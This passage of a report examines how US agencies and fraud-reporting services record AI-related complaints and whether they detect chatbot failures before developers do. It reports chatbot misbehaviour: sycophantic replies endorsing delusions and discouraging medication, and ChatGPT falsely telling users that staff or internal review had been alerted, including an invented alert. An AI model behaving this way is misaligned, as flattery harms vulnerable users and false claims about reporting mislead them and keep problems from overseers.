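# Consumer protection agencies and fraud-reporting services as early detectors of AI failures

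## Who hears about harm from AI products

Consumer protection agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforce the law against unfair and deceptive business practices and take complaints about companies. Fraud-reporting services, such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), take reports from victims of crime. The FTC and IC3 existed long before chatbots, and both now receive reports involving AI products. No company can test a product in every way people will use it, so some harms come to light only after release. People who notice these harms may report them to an agency or service before they tell the company, or instead of telling it.

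In March 2025 a woman in her fifties in Utah complained to the FTC about OpenAI's ChatGPT. She said her son was having a delusional breakdown, and the chatbot was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had paid OpenAI nothing. She wanted help stopping the advice, and had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a number for it. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* includes her complaint among those obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The FTC had removed the names, so Gizmodo could not check any of the accounts.

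### Where a harmed person can turn

The obvious place to report harm from an AI product is the company behind it. That company may be the developer, which builds the AI model, the deployer, which offers the public a product or service built on it, or both, as OpenAI is. A patient or a bank customer will often deal with a deployer and not know whose model it uses. Even people who know which company to contact can't always reach it. A ChatGPT subscriber in Pennsylvania complained that the chatbot had repeatedly said human support staff were handling the problem, and later said it had contacted nobody.

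The next place to report harm is a consumer agency, which in the United States can be the FTC or a state attorney general. The agency receives a complaint, meaning a consumer's report about a named company or product. The FTC mostly does not take up individual cases, though people who complain may expect it to. A spokesperson explained in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses them to decide where to investigate and to warn consumers about trends.

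If a criminal had taken the family's money, a fraud hotline, the police or a bank would have been a better choice. They handle fraud reports, in which a victim or a bank describes a suspected crime, often without naming any AI product. Speed matters most in these cases. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes home buyers who wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone posing as their attorneys. Their real attorneys contacted the receiving bank without success. After the buyers filed a complaint with IC3, an FBI team asked the bank to freeze the money, all of which was still in the account. A bank that suspects a crime must also file a suspicious activity report with the government's financial intelligence unit, whether or not the customer complains.

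Consumer groups also take calls. AARP, which represents older Americans, runs a fraud helpline and urges victims to report to the police and IC3. Other groups build their own cases. For example, the privacy organisation EPIC (2024) filed a complaint about OpenAI with the FTC.

Finally, courts hear about harm through lawsuits. They are slow but can force a company to hand over internal records. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Lee Irwin alleges that ChatGPT brought on a delusional disorder that put him in psychiatric facilities for 63 days. Lawsuits can also alert the agencies. Several states began investigating the chatbot company Character.AI only after a wrongful-death suit in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

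### Three kinds of harm

Much of what people call "AI harm" in complaint files and news reports falls into three categories, which differ in how much an investigator can learn from them about a model.

An **AI failure** is harm caused by how a deployed AI product behaves, including when someone uses it as intended. One person complained to the FTC of burning skin after following ChatGPT's instructions for cleaning a washing machine. Such a report can be close to direct evidence if the person attaches the conversation, because an investigator can then read the question and answer and put the same question to the current version of the model. Without the conversation, the investigator has only the person's memory of it. Even a full transcript doesn't show how often the model gives such advice. In the mental health cases, it also doesn't show how much of the decline the chatbot caused, because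 some of these users may already have been ill.

**AI-enabled fraud** is a crime in which the offender uses AI as a tool. Leib (2026), in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, describes how Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, wired $5,400 to Mexico after a caller claimed to have kidnapped her daughter. She heard sobbing in what she took for her daughter's voice, but her daughter was at work. Del Mastro's report gives the police a phone call and some money transfers to trace, but it contains almost no information about an AI model. Nobody has named a voice-cloning product, and if one was used, it may have worked as its maker intended. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, nevertheless lists the case as an AI incident. Its machine-written summary, in *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss*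 (2026), presents the voice cloning as fact, although it was only suspected.

Victims usually cannot tell whether AI was involved, which also affects the totals. The FBI counted more than $8 billion of losses from investment scams in 2025, of which $632 million came from scams with a reported link to AI. It concludes from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also appear if most of these scams used no AI.

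In the remaining category, **deceptive selling or design**, a company misleads people about what its AI product is or does, or builds the product to manipulate them. Some of these cases reveal facts about a model. The FTC alleged in 2025 that Workado advertised a tool for spotting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, when independent testing put it at 53 percent on general-purpose content. Other cases reveal nothing about a model, sometimes because the advertised model does not exist. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target advertising at people based on what their smart devices overheard. According to the FTC, which settled with the three firms for $930,000 in 2026, the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists.

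A single case can fall into more than one of these categories. On 14 October 2026 eight US states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, summarises the core allegation as breaking the laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe, while WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) leads with the harm to children. The states allege both an AI failure and a deceptive sale. They would need conversations and injuries as evidence of the failure, and advertisements and internal test results as evidence of the deception.

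The distinction also affects what an agency will do with a complaint. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), by August 2026 the FTC had cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, while still pursuing companies that make false claims about them. The Utah mother's complaint was about what a chatbot told her son and mentioned no advertising, so it probably falls in the area where the FTC has cut back.

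### What a developer sees and what it misses

A developer that runs its own chatbot starts with a large advantage over any agency because it can hold users' conversations, their support requests and the results of its own tests. Character.AI's records include private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, which is why 40 attorneys general intervened when the company went bankrupt. Some developers also search their conversations systematically. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations with its Claude chatbot to find uses that nobody had anticipated.

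Much of the harm, though, happens after the conversation ends. A transcript may contain the washing-machine instructions, but it won't show the burn that followed. If a user loses savings months after taking a chatbot's financial advice, the developer will not learn of it unless the user comes back and says so. Developers have even more trouble hearing from relatives. In the Utah case, the son was the user, and someone becoming delusional can look much like a satisfied customer in a transcript. His mother saw that something was wrong, but she had no account and no phone number to call.

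Developers also see little of what other companies build on their models. EPIC pointed out that OpenAI markets its models to millions of outside developers and deployers, including firms in financial services and real estate. A developer may process requests from a lender's software without knowing what the lender told the applicant or decided about the loan. The applicant may not know that the lender used an AI model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) found that governments and the public also have little visibility into how different sectors deploy AI.

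### Why a pile of reports is not yet evidence

One bad experience proves little about a product used by millions. Investigators look for a signal, a pattern across many reports that is unlikely to be due to chance and justifies an investigation. To judge whether a pattern is unusual, they normally need to know the usage base, the number of people who used the product or a particular version of it. Fifty reports of dangerous medical advice would be alarming for a product with ten thousand users but could mean very little for one with a hundred million.

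Gizmodo reported that the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year, when OpenAI put its weekly users at about 700 million. The tiny complaint rate these figures imply is meaningless, because the complaints went to one country's agency while the users were all over the world. Some of the 93 people could not cancel a subscription, and others had fallen for fake ChatGPT sites.

Under-reporting also makes it hard for an agency to estimate how many people have been harmed. Fifty complaints could mean 500 people were harmed if one in ten complains, or half a million if one in ten thousand does, and the agency can't tell which from the complaints alone. AARP warns that victims often don't report fraud. A user who has had bad advice from a chatbot may not even think of it as something to report.

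### Who can run a reporting system

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes what a purpose-built system would need. People affected by a particular AI product, including relatives, submit reports about specific experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the product behaves. The administrator also acts when the reports point to a problem, so the system's usefulness depends heavily on who has that role.

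A developer that runs the system knows when it changed the model, can quickly pull more data, and can fix the fault itself. But it can also set the scope too narrowly or ignore the results it sees.

An organisation that uses the product sees the consequences more directly. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose clinicians use an AI tool to write up appointments. The clinicians note the tool's mistakes, and the hospital keeps the tool's drafts alongside the corrections. If the tool keeps getting medication schedules wrong, the hospital can warn its staff and press the supplier to fix it. But the hospital cannot fix the tool itself, and it knows only about its own patients.

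An outsider that collects reports of harm, such as a government agency or a non-profit, has almost no information beyond the reports and cannot change the product, but it can put pressure on the company through publicity or the law. Adverse event reporting is a standing system that collects reports of harm from a product in use. The best-known American example is the national system that two federal health agencies run for reports of harm after vaccination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI and argued that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks the reports uncovered without new AI-specific powers. An outsider also has more influence where companies have a response duty, which requires them to answer a report within a set time.

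As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI products in mainstream use that does all of this. The well-known AI incident databases mostly collect news events, which are too varied to show how any one model behaves.

### What counts as early detection

An agency can have a complaint on file months before a company fixes the fault and still have detected nothing. Early detection takes more, and it has three conditions:

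- **Possession:** the body held the relevant information before the developer acted.
- **Recognition:** someone there saw that separate reports formed a pattern.
- **Effect:** that recognition caused something to change, such as a fix, a public warning or a legal order.

The possession condition uses the date when the developer acted, because outsiders can rarely establish when it first knew of a problem. This favours the agencies, since a developer may have known for months without acting. The effect condition is harder to meet than it looks. In 2020 and 2021 the non-profit Mozilla gathered reports from YouTube users about recommendations they regretted watching, and found that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm, so although Mozilla had recognised a pattern, outsiders cannot tell whether its work changed the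 product.

A case involving ChatGPT meets all three. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting replies from the chatbot that endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April without any agency being involved. Dai and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to the large number of similar posts on Twitter, where likes and retweets aggregated them.

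By then the FTC already had the complaint from Utah, which had arrived the month before. It concerned an earlier version of the chatbot but much the same kind of advice. When FedScoop asked later that year about the roughly 200 complaints against AI companies in the agency's database, the spokesperson did not say whether the FTC was using them to investigate any AI service. On that evidence, the mother's complaint meets only the possession condition.

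## How complaints and fraud reports are recorded and labelled

An agency can recognise patterns only in what it has recorded. Three US systems record very large numbers of reports: the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database, the FBI's IC3, and the complaint system of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. The FTC and the FBI make reports available to investigators, while the CFPB sends most complaints to the company concerned and expects an answer.

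An invented case could go to any of the three. Ruth, a retired nurse in Ohio, gets a text message that seems to come from her bank, urging her to move her savings to a "secure" account. She opens the bank's app and asks its AI assistant whether the message is genuine. The assistant, which the bank built on another company's model, says it is, and Ruth sends $6,200 to a criminal. The text message is ordinary fraud, and the criminal may not have used AI. The assistant's reply is an AI failure, and other customers may be getting the same reply. Ruth has a timestamped screenshot of the conversation and remembers that the assistant correctly warned her about a similar message two weeks earlier.

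### Consumer Sentinel

Ruth might start with the FTC's online form. The Department of Justice's *Report Fraud to the FTC* (2026) lists what she should have ready: the names of the people and companies involved, the phone numbers they used, the date of the scam, and the amount, date and method of any payment. Everything else goes in a comments box. She can leave out her contact details to protect her privacy, but then an investigator couldn't ask her for the screenshot. When she submits the form, she gets a report number and FTC tips on what to do next.

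Her report then enters Consumer Sentinel. Consumers submitted 3 million fraud reports to the database in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's testimony to a congressional committee, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FTC counts nearly 180 outside sources of data, but most of them only direct people to its form. Its list of contributors names 44 organisations that share their own complaints, including IC3, the CFPB, many state attorneys general, AARP and Microsoft's Cyber Crime Center. Apple is among those that refer people to the FTC. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are in neither group.

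The FTC can expand this network quickly. In 2025 it added 70 data sources, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). Some were toll authorities, probably because of the many scam texts about unpaid tolls. The FTC could presumably recruit AI companies in the same way.

According to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only law enforcement bodies may search the database. More than 2,000 US law enforcers and some foreign authorities have access. AARP can therefore contribute complaints but can't search them. The restriction makes sense because the reports contain personal details and a company under investigation could otherwise see the evidence against it. But it also prevents developers, who are best placed to fix a faulty model, from looking up complaints about their own products.

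Investigators also need words to search for. A complaint that names ChatGPT is easy to find, and the FTC retrieved such complaints when journalists requested them. Ruth's report names her bank and a phone number. The FTC's summary of subjects in Sentinel includes impostor scams and immigration services but has no entry for AI. An analyst would probably treat her report as an impostor scam, and the FTC received more than a million reports of those in 2025. The assistant's mistake would be on record only if Ruth described it in the comments box, and an investigator would find it only by reading her comments or searching for words she had used.

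The FTC's Consumer Sentinel database includes complaints from econsumer.gov, a site for cross-border disputes. The site's page *How We Use and Share Your Data* warns that agencies might never open a complaint. The FTC's *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* (2025) describes the reports in Sentinel as unverified, and the agency deletes them after five years.

### The Internet Crime Complaint Center

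IC3's form has seven steps. Ruth would first state whether she was the victim and then give her address, phone number and email. She would next enter the total loss and, if she wished, details of up to ten transactions, with fields for bank account numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. She could then enter whatever she knew about the offender, such as a name, phone number, website or internet address. A box for describing the incident holds 3,500 characters, and another takes technical material such as email headers. Finally, she would sign a statement that the information is true.

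The FBI form has no field for an AI product. Ruth could mention the assistant in the description, but the Department of Justice's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026) tells victims that transactions and the scammer's contact details matter most, and that extensive information about the scam "narrative" is not helpful. She can't attach her screenshot because IC3 accepts no attachments. The FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions* advise victims to keep chat transcripts and other evidence in case an investigating agency asks for them.

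This design suits the FBI's main purpose. With account numbers, its recovery team can ask a bank to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion it tried to save, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Analysts at the FBI's IC3 also group related complaints and send them to police forces for possible investigation. A shared bank account or phone number can connect two victims of the same criminal, but the structured fields would not connect two victims of the same faulty assistant if they had dealt with different criminals.

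Ruth should not expect a reply. IC3 does not investigate crimes itself, and the agencies that receive her complaint decide whether to pursue it.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The FBI began labelling complaints as AI-related in its figures for 2025. The table compares those complaints with all complaints to IC3. The percentages and averages are calculated from the FBI's totals.

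| | AI-related complaints | All IC3 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 (2.2% of all) | 1,008,597 |
| Reported losses | $893 million (4.3% of all) | $20.877 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | about $39,900 | about $20,700 |
| Share that were investment scams | 19% | 7% |
| Average loss, investment scams | about $145,100 | about $118,500 |
| Average loss, everything else | about $14,500 | about $13,100 |

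The average loss in AI-related complaints was almost twice the overall average, mostly because a much larger share of them concerned investment scams, where losses are unusually high. If the AI-related investment complaints had matched the average loss for all investment scams, and the other AI-related complaints had matched the average for all other crimes, the average AI-related loss would still have been about $33,600. The mix of crimes therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. AI may explain some of the rest, or people who lose more money may write more about how it happened, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

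Everything in the table also depends on how the FBI applied the AI label. IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add a crime type and other descriptive data. The AI label is available only after someone has chosen a crime type. The FBI's definition covers any complaint in which the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", and it does not require evidence that the offender used AI. The FBI nevertheless describes $30 million of the labelled losses as coming from business email scams "involving AI", which is a stronger claim than the definition supports.

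Victims' beliefs can push up the count of AI-related complaints. Someone who hears a bad imitation of a relative on a poor phone line may conclude that a computer cloned the voice. Someone who loses money to a fake investment platform advertising an AI trading program would refer to AI in their complaint even if the program never existed and a person wrote every message. News coverage and official warnings could also prompt more victims to mention AI, even if criminals' methods haven't changed.

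Other victims never suspect AI, and their complaints go unlabelled. The FBI explains that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its target. A victim sees only one of them and is unlikely to notice that AI wrote it. A cloned voice is easier to detect afterwards, because the relative whose voice was cloned can say that they never called. Complaints about mass-produced text are therefore probably less likely to be labelled than complaints about impersonation. Since the form has no question about AI, even a victim who suspects it may not think to mention it.

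Complaints from people aged 17 or younger carried the AI label more often (2.7 percent) than complaints from people aged 60 or over (1.6 percent). Younger people may be more likely to recognise AI or to mention it. Criminals may also use AI more often in the crimes that affect younger people, particularly extortion with sexual images. The count alone can't separate these explanations.

The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The FBI states that each complaint has exactly one crime type, but the types listed for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496, which leaves out 8,868 complaints, or 40 percent. Among all IC3 complaints, 24 percent are missing from the breakdown. The FBI's notes on its data don't explain the difference, so the comparison between investment scams and everything else is approximate.

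The label does not identify the AI product, however accurate it is, so a voice-cloning company could not use it to learn whether criminals prefer its software to a competitor's. If Ruth did mention the bank's assistant, an analyst could give her complaint the same label, and it would count alongside complaints about cloned voices and fake trading programs even though the AI belonged to her bank.

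### The CFPB sends the complaint to the company

Ruth has a better chance of getting an answer about the assistant if she complains to the CFPB. Her complaint would record the financial product, the problem, the company, her location, and whether she had already tried to resolve the matter with the bank. She could describe what happened in her own words and attach documents such as the screenshot. She could also give her age and any military connection, which the CFPB uses to compare groups of consumers.

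The bureau handles only complaints about an identifiable company and the person's own experience with a financial product or service. It could take Ruth's complaint about a bank's assistant, but not one about a general chatbot's medical advice. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau sent nearly 6 million complaints to more than 4,000 companies in 2025, after several years of steep growth, 97 percent of them within a day. It referred 3 percent of the complaints it received to other regulators and found 7 percent not actionable.

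Once a company receives a complaint, it has 15 calendar days to respond. If it needs longer, it must send an interim explanation within that time and a final response within 60 days. Neither Sentinel nor IC3 requires companies to respond. Companies met the deadlines for 99.6 percent of complaints in 2025, but missed them for 31 percent of student loan complaints.

A complete response must deal with every issue the consumer raised and include any relevant documents. The company also chooses a category for the outcome: money, some other relief (such as correcting a record), or only an explanation. Companies closed 83 percent of the complaints they received about current and savings accounts with only an explanation, and 10 percent with money. Ruth is therefore likely to get only an explanation, perhaps that she authorised the transfer herself.

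The category describes what Ruth received, so an investigator can learn very little about the assistant from it. "Closed with explanation" would be accurate whether or not her bank corrected the software. If her complaint and the bank's written reply mention the assistant, someone at the CFPB could still find the problem by reading them. The bureau's staff check whether responses are complete and whether companies choose the right categories, but neither check requires them to find out whether other customers received the same advice.

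Companies can also return a complaint without a substantive answer if they suspect fraud, are in a legal dispute with the consumer, or think that an unauthorised third party filed it. The CFPB leaves these complaints out of its public database. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints because of suspected fraud, and one credit reporting company returned more than 90 percent of them. Many of those suspicions may have been correct, but that company's decisions still had a large effect on which complaints outside researchers could see.

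A company may also send back a complaint made against the wrong company. Ruth has an account with her bank but no relationship with the developer of the bank's model. If she had found out the developer's name and complained about the developer instead, it could have sent the complaint back.

The complaint field that records earlier contact with the company could help establish who knew about a problem first. In 88 percent of complaints about credit reporting, consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. If they were right, the company often heard about the problem before the CFPB did. Companies give different figures for how often consumers contact them first, so a researcher would need the date and content of the earlier contact to check.

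### Do complaints to the CFPB lead to enforcement?

Answering complaints one at a time may help consumers without leading to wider action. Dai and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from the CFPB's complaint database have not triggered further enforcement or legislation. They attribute this to the bureau's emphasis on resolving individual complaints, and note that academic researchers have found worrying trends by analysing the same data as a whole.

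The CFPB's account of its work contradicts part of this description. Its staff analyse the text and documents that consumers and companies submit to understand which problems come up and how companies deal with them. The bureau also compares complaints by product, region and consumer group. This is the kind of aggregation Dai and colleagues want, but the bureau's account of it is not evidence that it led to a lawsuit or a new law.

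The FTC has testified that many of its fraud cases "originate from, or are built with" Sentinel data, but its testimony does not separate these two uses. The database helps to detect a problem when a complaint leads staff to open an investigation, but only supplies evidence when they open a case after a newspaper story and then search for complaining customers.

Sentinel, the FTC's database, also makes the claim about the CFPB harder to test. The CFPB shares its complaints with Sentinel, so a state attorney general could find a pattern in them and bring a case that a search of the CFPB's own lawsuits would miss. Dai and colleagues may be right, but they make the claim only "to the best of our knowledge," and the evidence doesn't support a stronger one. Settling the question would require internal records showing what prompted each investigation.

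### Reporting in Britain and Australia

Other countries divide this work differently. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, Ruth would use Report Fraud, which the City of London Police runs. It replaced Action Fraud over the winter of 2025–26. Police analysts look for links between reports and pass some of the reports to local forces, much as IC3 does.

In Australia she could report to Scamwatch, which is run by the National Anti-Scam Centre. The centre is part of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, a regulator, and works directly with banks, phone companies and online platforms. A report can help get a phone number blocked or a website taken down even if the police never open a case. This arrangement is more promising for AI failures because it gets information to companies that can act on it. The commission also shares complaints with Consumer Sentinel, whereas the FTC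 lists no British contributor to it.

However, both services exist to deal with fraud, so neither is a natural place to report harmful advice from a chatbot when no criminal was involved.

### What the forms leave out

None of the three US systems has fields designed for investigating an AI failure. People filing reports can include some relevant information in a comments box or an attached document, but an agency can't easily sort or count reports by it. The next table lists what an investigator would need and the closest information the existing systems collect.

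| Missing information | Why an investigator needs it | Closest existing record |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer and developer, listed separately | To know who chose how to use the model and who can change it | FTC and CFPB: the company the consumer names. IC3: the suspected offender |
| Model and version | To test the same model and compare reports before and after an update | Free text only |
| Transcript | To see the exact question and answer | CFPB: attached documents. FTC and IC3: whatever the person types in |
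| Settings | To reproduce the conditions, including the deployer's instructions, any stored memory and connected tools | Free text only |
| Date of onset | To see whether the behaviour began after a change to the product | FTC: date of the scam. IC3: dates of payments |

The date a failure began is easy to confuse with the date of the loss. The FTC and IC3 would both ask Ruth for the date of her bank transfer. Her memory of a correct warning two weeks earlier is more useful for investigating the assistant, because it suggests that something changed in between. If customers of several banks described the same change in the same two weeks, an investigator would have reason to ask whether those banks had all received a new version of one model.

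Some harms also have no single date. Dai and colleagues distinguish reports about one exchange from reports about a longer series, and give the example of a chatbot that spends two weeks telling someone's partner that they are a "chosen one". One screenshot would not show how that developed. An investigator might need many conversations and anything the chatbot had stored about the user from earlier ones.

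An agency that collected all this would have to protect it, because full conversations can contain medical details, family disputes and other people's names. Longer forms could also put people off reporting, and few consumers could fill in a field for the model version. Ruth, for example, doesn't know which version she used or even which company made the model.

She does know the name of her bank and the exact time of the conversation. If the bank keeps adequate logs, those two facts could be enough to identify the model, version and settings. An agency could get much of the missing information by adding a few simple questions to its form: whether an AI product was involved, where the person used it, when the conversation took place, and whether they still have a copy. The bank or the developer would have to supply the rest.

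## Who noticed first: users, agencies or developers

How an agency records complaints matters little if the developer has already found the fault, or if nobody at the agency reads the complaints in time. Four cases have enough public dates to compare who held the relevant information, who recognised a pattern and who acted. Two involve ChatGPT, one Character.AI's companion chatbots, and one banks' customer service chatbots.

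### The update that OpenAI withdrew in five days

OpenAI's testers were the first people known to have noticed a problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of them said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI released the update because other tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

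That trial asked whether users liked the updated model, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too eager to please them. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found a sharper disagreement inside the company. According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but OpenAI overruled the team when trials showed that users kept coming back.

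OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff had concluded from usage data and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. Free users had it back by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). The first correction came three days after the release began, and the full withdrawal took about five. Dai and colleagues date the update to the third week of April, slightly earlier than OpenAI does, which would make the interval a week or more.

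Meanwhile, users had been posting examples in public, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports from users, AI experts and former executives. The fault was easy to publicise because it affected almost everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. OpenAI mentions "user feedback" in its account but doesn't say how much came from social media. The posts may have prompted the withdrawal or confirmed what OpenAI's staff could already see.

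No consumer agency works at this speed. Even the CFPB allows a company 15 days to answer a complaint.

Withdrawing the update also left part of the problem in place. On 11 April, almost two weeks before OpenAI released the update, a ChatGPT user in Washington State had a 57-minute conversation in which the chatbot repeatedly assured them that they were not hallucinating, then suggested that its assurances might have been hallucinations. The user complained to the FTC. The update could not have caused that exchange.

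### What Reddit users were posting in 2024

People had been forming emotional ties to ChatGPT for some time. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering December 2022 to November 2025. Software sorted the posts into recurring topics, and a language model described each topic and labelled the posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3 percent in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to the chatbot rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025.

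Both trends turned upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers allowed turning points only on the dates of twelve major releases, so the match is less precise than it looks. They also note that OpenAI had introduced a memory feature the month before GPT-4o, and do not claim that GPT-4o caused the change.

The researchers then asked when someone watching the forum could have spotted the trend. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, works in four steps:

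1. Software learns a set of topics from the posts so far, and learns them again if they stop describing new posts well.
2. A person chooses which topics to watch.
3. Each day, a statistical test compares the share of new posts on a chosen topic with that topic's past average.
4. The system sends an alert once the evidence is strong enough that the share has grown by more than 5 percent of its earlier level.

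An ordinary significance test repeated every day for years would eventually give a false alarm. PuLSE uses tests designed for continuous checking, and the researchers capped the chance of ever sending a false alert about the chosen topics at 10 percent.

When run on the historical posts, PuLSE sent an alert about therapy as early as 29 October 2024. That was 169 days after GPT-4o's release and six months before OpenAI withdrew the April update. But the researchers chose the topic in 2026, knowing that it had become important, and the result depended heavily on that choice. The version of the therapy topic that the software had learned by March 2023 never triggered an alert, and a broader topic covering medical and psychological advice triggered one later.

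An alert would also have shown a change in use rather than an AI failure. A fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship were personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8 percent of all posts. Somebody would have had to read the posts to learn whether people were being harmed. Journalists had noticed the trend too. Dai, Garcia and colleagues cite a Washington Post article on AI therapy dated 25 October 2024, four days before their alert, although they describe most coverage from that period as anecdotal.

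The forum's main advantage over an agency was volume. It produced a median of 107 usable posts a day, while the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year. PuLSE could not have found a gradual trend in so few complaints. But a person could have read all 93, and some described problems much more specific than growing emotional use.

### Delusions: what the FTC had on file

By the end of April 2025, the FTC had received at least three complaints in which ChatGPT apparently supported someone's false beliefs. The first came from the mother in Utah in March, the second from the user in Washington, and the third from a user in Virginia in their early sixties. Over several weeks, ChatGPT told the Virginia user stories about murder investigations, surveillance and threats to assassinate them. When the user asked whether the stories were real, it said they were or gave a poetic answer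 that seemed to confirm them. The user reported going more than 24 hours without sleep.

The earliest news story Dai, Garcia and colleagues could find about ChatGPT-induced psychosis appeared in Rolling Stone in May 2025. The FTC had three similar accounts, from three states, before this first known press report.

Three complaints could not show that ChatGPT was making people ill, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had delusions anyway. But the complaints described similar behaviour by the chatbot, which would have justified asking OpenAI whether it had seen the same thing. There is no public evidence that anyone at the FTC connected them. The Virginia user had asked for the report to go to OpenAI's safety leadership, a step the FTC's complaint process doesn't include.

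The FTC received only 93 complaints about ChatGPT a year, so volume does not explain why it missed the serious cases. The file that FedScoop (2025) published mixes disputed charges, lost documents, usage limits and privacy worries. One person had lost money to a fake hotel-review job on a website with "openai" in its address. A customer in Taiwan reported that ChatGPT's instructions had wiped storage drives containing evidence for a lawsuit. Reading past the billing disputes to find such cases would have taken an analyst perhaps a day for each year of complaints, but somebody first had to decide to search for ChatGPT among the millions of reports in Sentinel.

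The public learned of the complaints in August 2025, about five months after the one from Utah, because Gizmodo had requested them. Gizmodo published eight of the 93, dated from February to July. It chose them because they were disturbing, so their dates don't show whether such complaints were becoming more common.

### Delusions: what OpenAI had been told

OpenAI received its own warnings in March 2025, the same month as the complaint from Utah. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and the copy of the article on Magzter quotes Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, as saying that this alerted the company to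 the "new behaviour". So the FTC did not clearly have the information first, and OpenAI recognised before the FTC that separate reports had something in common.

OpenAI had reasons to look even earlier. Its safety document for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, included a section on emotional reliance. In March 2025 it released research on the same subject with outside academics. The researchers found more loneliness and emotional dependence among the heaviest tenth of users, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. The finding was a correlation, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

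In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been tracking mental health and personal use closely "for the past year or so". If he was right, OpenAI was already watching the trend when PuLSE would have sent its alert, so the Reddit posts could have preceded the company's public response but not its private knowledge of the trend. However, a company can track emotional use without recognising delusions, and the New York Times concluded that OpenAI did not see the scale of the disturbing conversations.

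Some warnings never reached anyone at OpenAI. Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, alleges in a lawsuit published by Tech Justice Law (2025) that ChatGPT drew him into delusions in May 2025, after about two years of ordinary use. The delusions lasted around three weeks, according to Fortune (2025), and he broke out of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full conversations and found that Brooks had tried to report the problem through ChatGPT itself so that OpenAI could fix it for other people. According to Futurism, ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation for internal review, and when Brooks asked for proof, it invented an automatic alert. The Pennsylvania subscriber who complained to the FTC in April had received a similar false promise.

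Other people did reach the company, apparently without much effect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges OpenAI suspended her stalker's account over activity it had flagged as related to weapons, then restored it the next day after a human review. She also says the company called her abuse notice "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up. If her allegations are accurate, OpenAI held more information about that user than any agency could have had.

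OpenAI had ChatGPT users' conversations, but that did not guarantee that anyone at the company would notice a crisis in one of them. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By March 2025 he was telling it that it was his only friend, according to transcripts his family gave to PolitiFact. He later took his own life, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

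### How common such cases are

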